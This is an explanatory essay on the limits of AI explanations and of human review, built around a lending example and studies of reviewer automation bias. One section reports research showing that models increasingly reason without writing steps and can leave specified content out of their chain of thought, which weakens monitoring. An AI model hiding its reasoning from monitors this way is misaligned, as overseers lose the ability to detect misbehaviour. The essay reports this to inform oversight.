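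*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who sees only an attribution has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to a changed input. The result applies to models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, and to methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and which treat each input separately if the model does so. A positive share does not mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and a share of zero does not mean that the model ignores the input.

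This is a worst-case result, since the guarantee would have to hold for every model in the class, and the result does not apply to linear models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods could fail on average with real models, in tests on eight standard datasets. As an alternative, they suggest deciding what you want to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, the lender can rerun the nurse's application with a higher income to find out whether that would have helped her.

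Correlated inputs also make it difficult to rank inputs by their importance to a model. Suppose the lender's data include both missed payments and reminder letters, which nearly always rise together. Two equally accurate models could rely on different ones, so a ranking would have to change when the lender switched models or it would misdescribe one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. It is more honest for the lender to give up completeness and leave the two inputs unranked, which also avoids the conflict.

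The broadest of these results concerns what an explanation adds to the prediction alone. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a person who knows what type of model the lender uses and what it predicted for one applicant, which many models would fit. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases. They prove that counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions of unlimited complexity, that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and that adding any finite number of further explanations doesn't help.

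A counterfactual explanation may show that an applicant would get the loan, but only at one exact income. If the model can be arbitrarily complicated, it might approve her at 30,000 euros and refuse her at 31,000. Explanations become informative once the recipient also knows that the model is simple in some respect, for instance that it is a decision tree with only a few splits or that its score cannot change abruptly. The lender can check such properties, but the applicant has to take them on trust. That matters when the two are in dispute because, as Günther and colleagues note in reviewing earlier research, different explanation methods often give widely different results and a provider can manipulate them.

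### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what evidence should, by a lender's own standards, make it reverse a decision that an applicant believes was wrong. Most research on explanations for applicants instead assumes that the decision was right and examines how they could get a different one next time.

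They find that popular explanations don't provide that evidence, even when combined with common sense. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, and she rightly finds this absurd. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong about at least one application similar to hers. But most models make some errors, and this one may still be right about her. The paper proves similar results for counterfactuals and for anchors, which are rules stating which of her inputs were enough to produce the decision.

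Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Engineers make some arbitrary choices when they build a model, such as the random numbers used to start training, and other choices would have produced different but equally good models. If a lender refused an applicant, and 30 out of 100 such models would approve her, the chance that the refusal was an error, meaning a decision that the true probabilities wouldn't support, would be roughly 30 per cent or more. This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model.

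It would probably not have helped the nurse, since all 100 models would have received the same false record. Her case belongs to the second kind, incorrect inputs. The paper's examples of this kind include public records that belong to someone else with the same name. An applicant can contest the decision if she proves the true value and it changes the model's result. The paper therefore argues that applicants should be able to see the data behind the decision and test the model with other values. The third kind is evidence for which the model has no input. A student accused of cheating can show handwritten notes and early drafts to her professor, who would take them into account, but a model with a fixed list of inputs cannot.

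Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) recounts that they expected these explanations to help people contest the decisions as well as understand them. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the proposal never specified when a challenge should succeed.

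The nurse's case suggests that both sides are partly right. The statement that she would have got the loan without the missed payments doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, but she can learn from it which entry to dispute and that correcting it would change the result. She then only has to prove that the debt isn't hers. The other counterfactual, about her income, gives her nothing to dispute. For an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, a full list of the data the lender used may be more useful than any single explanation.

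### Explanation Cards

Even people who only want to act on an explanation can read too much into it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000, which she plans to do over two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and perhaps earning more. If the bank's model is complicated, both assumptions can be false, and she has no way of knowing whether they are.

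An Explanation Card is a short text that accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions can safely be drawn from it. The provider, who has access to the model, calculates the range of inputs within which the explanation's advice holds and fills in a template. One sample card, for a decision tree trained on old German credit data, tells an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, saving more would also work, provided that she does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the result.

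The condition about the checking account is strange, and a plain counterfactual would have hidden it. An applicant or officer who reads it may well ask why the model works that way. This may turn out to be the most useful thing about the cards, although they are presented mainly as protection against misreading. The guaranteed range around a counterfactual also has a mathematical benefit, because a counterfactual is informative in the sense of the same group's earlier paper if and only if it has such a range.

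A card for SHAP is harder to write. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease and sees a chart in which the SHAP value for age rises as patients get older. The model might still rate her patient as a lower risk if he were older, though the chart naturally suggests the opposite. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction falls with age because the SHAP values of the other inputs change at the same time. The card adds two lines to the chart that show how much the prediction can change with age among similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should draw no conclusion from the chart.

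The cards disclose the limits of explanations, but they rely on the provider to calculate and report those limits correctly. User studies are still to come, so nobody yet knows whether applicants or doctors would understand the cards.

### The case for using readable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would duplicate it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its reader cannot tell which. Günther and colleagues quote her description of post-hoc explanations as "misleading and often wrong" in their paper on informative explanations.

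Rudin also rejected the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. When data come in meaningful columns, as they do in a loan application, many models often predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. An organisation that looks for a simple one may lose little or no accuracy.

The usual reply is that readable models may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee had already observed that complex models often achieve the best results on large modern datasets, and post-hoc methods let an organisation keep such a model. If a readable model predicted defaults noticeably worse, applicants would suffer too, because the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid. A lender can check this by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same past loans. Rudin's argument seems strongest here, where the inputs are few and the comparison is easy to run.

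It is weaker for images and free text, for which a short list of rules rarely works. A more modest defence of post-hoc methods is that engineers can use even inexact explanations to look for faults in a model, then confirm what they find by other means. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified messages as Christian or atheist with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

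The mathematical results mostly support Rudin. Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful explanations for every case exist only if the model is already simple, and they prove one version of this for data in tables. The Explanation Cards are therefore a compromise, since they identify where a complicated model happens to behave simply. A readable model still accepts false data. With the four-cell table, the lender would still have refused the nurse, but an officer looking at it would have seen both counterfactuals at once and how much depended on the missed payments.

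### Reasons written by a language model

Organisations can now also use a language model to write the reasons. In one arrangement, a conventional model produces the score and the language model turns the attributions for that score into a letter. The letter can be no more reliable than the attributions, and the language model may add mistakes of its own. In the other, the language model reads the file and makes the recommendation itself, often after writing out intermediate steps known as a chain of thought.

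Reasons written by a language model are easy to read and can mention anything in the file, including a wrong address. But they may not be faithful, meaning they may not report what actually produced the output. The model generates them piece by piece like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match the computation behind the recommendation. A lender can test for some mismatches. If the letter to the nurse mentions only her income, the lender can remove the missed payments from the file and run the model again. If the recommendation changes to approval, the letter left out something the result depended on.

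Most recent evidence comes from research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Developers want to detect misbehaviour by reading the agents' written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this approach, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could undermine it.

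In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. This was fairly reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning text on request is less likely to be able to hide things in it. The outlook was worse by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that improved basic training makes models better at solving problems without writing any steps, and that later stages of training can increase their control over what they write. The company calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily written reasoning can be monitored, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

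The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, came to a similar conclusion in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps, and they are better at leaving out specified content when told to. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that the models still struggled to keep this up over very long texts, and that AISI gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

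These studies measure what models can do, often under explicit instructions, not how often the stated reasons for a credit refusal are false. A model that could have reached its answer silently may still write down the steps it used. But the studies weaken the case for treating a convincing explanation as evidence of what caused the decision, because the more a model can work out without writing, the less its written reasons need to contain.

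An officer can most safely use such text as a list of claims to check. If a language model writes that the address on the defaulted loan has never been the nurse's, the officer can open the credit record and compare the addresses. He can do this whether or not that observation influenced the model's recommendation. If the text contains only the claim that her overall profile suggests a high risk, he has nothing to check.

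## How well reviewers catch AI errors

A written explanation gives a credit officer a list of claims to check, but he may not check them. To find out whether reviewers do, researchers give them cases with known answers, make some of the AI advice wrong, and count how much of the wrong advice the reviewers accept. A lender can't run this test on its ordinary files because it doesn't know which refusals are wrong.

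Most of these experiments report average accuracy, but the cases in which the AI is wrong matter most for oversight. If the AI is usually right and people follow it more closely, their average accuracy rises even though they catch fewer of its errors.

### Reviewers who see only the AI's answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

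| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the detection rate, d. Even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Each group also rejected nearly a fifth or more of the right ones. A real system that was correct on 28 of the 40 images would have scored 70 per cent by itself. At the rates in the table, very experienced readers using it would have scored about 71 per cent and inexperienced readers about 62 per cent.

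The experiment compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap arises because right advice helped. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do and that the readings had no clinical consequences.

A smaller study in the same review does include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The AI's failure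 to flag a cancer was enough to make trained readers less likely to find it. A lender that sends its officers only flagged files should expect a similar effect if they occasionally glance at the rest.

Some of this may not be specific to AI, because people who are unsure tend to take advice from any source. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they thought came from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

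Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

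In one trial in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions, or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression. Such under-reliance also harms patients, but a hospital worried only about automation bias would not look for it.

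### What explanations change

An experiment published in 2021 gave early grounds to doubt the usual argument for explanations, that seeing the reasons for a recommendation helps reviewers tell good ones from bad ones. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Maia Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Machine-learning recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, judged against an expert consensus. Wrong recommendations made the choices worse when they came with brief, easily understood explanations.

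In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. People judged the sentiment of product reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

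Recent experiments with fluent explanations written by language models have mostly shown the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants' accuracy was about the same in all four groups. Those who read explanations relied on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

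Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested AI explanations on real proposals in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health innovation contest run by MIT Solve. According to a UMass seminar abstract, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners, and together they made 3,002 assessments. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some also saw its written reasons. An assessment counted as correct if it matched the judgement of an expert panel.

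Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the latest version of the study, in which AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly overrules a wrong recommendation. Evaluators who saw reasons became especially willing to follow advice to reject, and so turned down more proposals that the panel wanted to advance. Okoone, a technology company that summarised the study, reports that evaluators shown GPT-4's recommendations, with or without reasons, agreed with them roughly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who never saw its advice. If those figures are right, the reasons affected which recommendations people followed more than how many.

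"Wrong" in this study means different from the panel's judgment, and experts can misjudge an innovation. Still, the result is uncomfortable for a lender whose officers review refusals, because the evaluators stopped checking when they read fluent reasons for saying no, and the officers would be reading the same kind of reasons.

### Why better averages can hide worse oversight

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on this problem. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether photographed moles were harmless or melanoma, first alone and then with AI help, or the other way round. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 images. The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

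| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map of influential areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the best results on average but the worst when the AI was wrong, because people deferred to the AI more. If they had reacted the same way to a weaker AI that was right less than about 58 per cent of the time, the written explanation would have produced worse average results than the bare prediction.

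Suppose an explanation made the lender's officers more deferential, halving both their detection rate and their false override rate. The careful officers would leave 237 errors instead of 174, while the overconfident officers would leave 345 instead of 390. The explanation would harm the applicants of good reviewers and help the applicants of bad ones, because deferring to the AI is an improvement for someone whose overrides are mostly wrong. An experiment that recruits people with little skill at the task can therefore find that explanations help without showing that they help anyone spot errors.

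Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The physicians' accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 18 when they also saw a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly reduced their accuracy. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports the researchers' interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the explanation against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

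That is plausible, and medical students given the same task did defer more than the physicians. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. The mammography readers started with much higher accuracy and lost a great deal of it.

### Explanations that helped

Some experiments have found benefits. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points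 higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

Part of the advantage of written-out reasoning may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases where AI support could have made the most difference. Another analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the reasoning.

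When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning and 31 per cent if it came with little or no explanation. When the AI gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead, they followed the wrong first entry 80 per cent of the time. The lists were about as long as the step-by-step texts, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a list gives the impression that somebody has already considered the alternatives.

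Explanations have also modestly improved dermatologists' accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, rose from 84.0 per cent with AI predictions alone to 86.3 per cent when the AI also explained them.

Citations seem a more promising form of explanation, because a reviewer can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that answers dermatology questions with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported them, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected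 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

That is a large improvement, but the published counts imply that CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have done better by copying all of its answers. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

In 48 cases, CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer. When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so the misleading citations may have accompanied harder questions. The physicians did read and weigh the evidence, as advocates of explanation ask reviewers to do, but a source can appear to support a wrong answer.

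### Why the results differ

How well people catch AI errors depends a lot on how much effort checking takes. Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the answer easier to check. In easier mazes, the explanation made little difference because participants could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the answer. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

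Most explanations can't be checked as easily as a path through a maze, which anyone can trace to see whether it hits a wall. An officer can't test a feature attribution for the nurse this way, but can check the address on the defaulted loan in a minute. The contest evaluators had no quick way to check whether an idea would succeed.

Sánchez similarly hypothesizes that AI has helped doctors most when it points to a region of an image that they can then inspect, and less when it gives them a diagnosis in prose, which takes nearly as much thought to verify as to work out. No trial has tested this directly.

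Incentives also affect what people do with advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. A third had no AI help, a third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The two AI groups also saw LIME explanations of how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant.

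The researchers warned people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these people followed its advice as often as others followed the fair system's. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Human reviewers therefore let discriminatory advice through and also reintroduced discrimination when they overrode the fair system.

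The professionals in the banking experiment had a financial reason to accept the discriminatory advice. They earned whatever their chosen applicant repaid, and the generic system predicted repayment better than the fair one, with 92 per cent accuracy against 84 per cent in the researchers' tests. In later interviews and workshops, participants indicated that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Only 13 volunteers took part in those sessions, so the findings suggest a motive but do not show how common it is. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer rules on when to override the system, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

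People may also avoid an explanation that would make them uncomfortable with a profitable choice. Harvard's D^3 Institute describes an experiment in which participants decided which of two unemployed people should receive a real loan of $10,000. About 80 per cent chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see how it had reached them. Giving loan officers the option to see the reasons for a refusal is of little use to applicants if the officers choose not to look.

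Reviewers can add most when they have information that the model lacks. Most experiments rule this out by design. Gaudeul and colleagues, for example, gave their models the same applicant details that the professionals saw. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Patrick Hemmer, Max Schemmer and colleagues instead gave people who were estimating house prices some information that the AI lacked, and the people and the AI together outperformed either alone. Xu and colleagues noticed something similar in individual photographs. The AI did better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the image contained atypical symptoms or something unexpected. A credit officer has this kind of advantage over the lender's model if he can see the nurse's full credit record.

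### Which remedies work

Perhaps the most popular remedy is to ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues compared this with showing the advice first. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion and a written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Yet once everyone had worked both with and without the AI, final accuracy was about the same in either order. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered first, but this did not stop them from abandoning right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

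Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation therefore offers some protection against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, but less against a persuasive argument that comes later. It also takes a lot of time. If an officer must form his own view of 3,000 files before seeing the recommendations, the model saves the lender little work.

Designers can also force people to think before they accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. The designs required participants to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. Taken together, they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings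 to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so an organisation that chooses software based on staff preferences could easily reject the most effective design.

The evidence for displaying uncertainty is fairly encouraging. Marusich and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. They also describe a 2025 comparison of ways to guide people's reliance on language models. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the model appropriately, while other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. These measures can help only if the system's estimated uncertainty is high when it is wrong, and it may not be in the nurse's case.

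General AI training has not yet been shown to help reviewers catch errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the language model's advice on three of six cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it wasn't enough to keep the errors from affecting the physicians' reasoning.

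Practice on a system's actual failures has a better rationale. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested it in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people who were learning to run a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the decision aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though many still checked less than they should have. Their training was the opposite of the radiologists', who saw ten correct suggestions in a row. Although the study is small and old, it seems sensible for the lender to show new officers some refusals that turned out to be wrong.

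The contest study also suggests having the AI give reasons both for and against a proposal. The researchers recommended testing this but have not done so.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The size of these effects won't carry over directly to an office or a hospital. Researchers include many errors in their experiments so that they can measure how often reviewers catch them. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of cases in the main part of the mammography experiment and in half of the cases in the AI literacy trial. Since people tend to pay less attention when a machine rarely fails, these experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work. On the other hand, doctors and loan officers may be more careful than participants reviewing 20 invented cases, because they can face consequences for a mistake.

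Professionals at work can also do things that experiments rarely allow, such as telephoning the applicant, examining the patient or asking a colleague. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis from a photograph alone differs greatly from normal practice. How much a lender's officers would outperform the participants in these studies depends largely on whether they have time to use the additional information.

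A large trial in Swedish breast screening shows that AI can be useful even though reviewers are susceptible to wrong advice. Sánchez summarises its results for 105,934 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. It also reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds, which could indicate that screening had missed them, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76).

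The trial compared two complete ways of working and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. It was possible to run because missed cancers eventually become apparent, whereas a lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Much of the advice in these experiments also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks. Better advice would raise the average accuracy of people who follow it, but the remaining errors would be fewer and probably less obvious. These experiments can't show how well reviewers would catch those errors.

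An hour-long experiment cannot show what happens to reviewers over months either. A study of four Polish endoscopy centres, also in Sánchez's review, gives an early indication. It followed 19 experienced doctors whose centres had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so different patients or seasonal variation might explain some of the fall. If the AI caused it, reviewers may gradually lose the skill they need to notice when the machine is wrong.

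## How experts can validate a system before it is used

Because reviewers miss so many errors, a lender should look for the model's errors before its officers start to rely on it. People who know lending can do much of this work without seeing the model's code, but they need to know what goes into the model, what comes out and what happened to earlier applicants. The table sets out eight steps. The times are rough estimates for the invented lender and assume an officer takes half an hour to read a file in full.

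| Step | What the experts need | What they produce | Time and skill | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the use and the unacceptable errors | Lending policy, past complaints | A page of uses, exclusions and error limits | A day; lending and legal knowledge | Uses that staff invent later |
| Check the target | The provider's definition of what the model predicts | A list of people whom the target misrepresents | A few days; knowledge of how the records arise | Distortions that leave no trace in any record |
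| Inspect data and labels | A few hundred raw records | A list of faults and how common they are | One or two weeks; experience with such records | Data that the provider withholds |
| Judge past cases blind | 200 refusals mixed with 200 approvals | An error rate with a margin | 200 hours; experienced credit officers | Rare errors |
| Compare groups | Extra files from small groups | An error rate for each group | About 100 hours a group; some statistics | Groups that the lender doesn't record |
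| Check calibration | Predictions and repayments for past loans | Predicted and actual default rates | A day or two; an analyst | Refused applicants |
| Run silently | Live applications | Faults in the live data, disagreements with officers | One to three months, mostly waiting | How officers react to the output |
| Set conditions | All the results | Approval with limits and grounds for withdrawal | A meeting or two; authority to say no | Problems that nobody measured |

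### What the system is for and what it predicts

A statement of intended use should be specific enough that people can tell when a use falls outside it. "Supports lending decisions" covers almost anything, but "recommends approval or refusal of personal loans of up to 20,000 euros" excludes mortgages and credit limits. The experts also write down which errors the lender considers intolerable, such as a refusal based on a stranger's debt, and the highest rate it will accept for other errors. They should do this before they see any results, because afterwards people may have a reason to call the model's actual error rate acceptable.

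The experts then ask what the model predicts. The lender wants to know who will repay, but the provider may have trained the model on something easier to count, such as any payment more than five days late. People whose wages arrive just after the due date would then look like bad risks.

Software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who were, on average, healthier. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

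The model did not use race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated how ill they were. Testing the model's cost predictions would have reassured its developers, because Black and White patients with the median score went on to cost similar amounts, on average $5,147 and $4,995.

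The researchers then trained three models that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients with the highest scores were Black. The share was 21.0 per cent for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent for active chronic conditions. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so accuracy alone gave little reason to choose between them, but someone who knew why ill people sometimes have low medical bills would have had a reason to do so. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients were more ill than other patients with the same scores, and adding health to the target reduced this gap by 84 per cent.

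Doctors could consider other patients for the programme, but this human review had not solved the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random at each score, and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been picked.

### Data and labels

Experts inspect the data by comparing raw records with what the model receives. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, asks in *Guideline E-23* (2025) for data that are accurate, representative of the people the model will assess, traceable and up to date. At the lender, an officer could take a few hundred records, trace every default back to the original loan, and compare names, birth dates and addresses. This could reveal, before the nurse applies, that the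 credit agency mixes up people with the same name.

Labels are the recorded answers used to train or test a model. Researchers who study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often label cases automatically by looking for patients who had both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated are then labelled as not having it. If a model misses the same patients the doctors missed, the test counts its answers as correct.

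Experts should also look for inputs that reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. An early sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A lender's equivalent would be a field that staff fill in only after a customer stops paying. A model that used this field would do very well on old files but lose that advantage with new applicants, because the field would still be blank.

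### How many past cases to read

The provider tested the model on other lenders' customers. To test it locally, the lender can run it on last year's applications and draw 200 of the model's refusals at random. The lender should mix them with approvals, so that the officers reviewing them can't infer the model's recommendation, and remove the original decision and anything added later. Experienced officers then decide each case and check its data.

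Suppose they find that 20 of the 200 refusals, or 10 per cent, were wrong. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the error rate and n the number of files. Here it comes to about 4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6 and 14 per cent. That means between 180 and 420 wrong refusals a month. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

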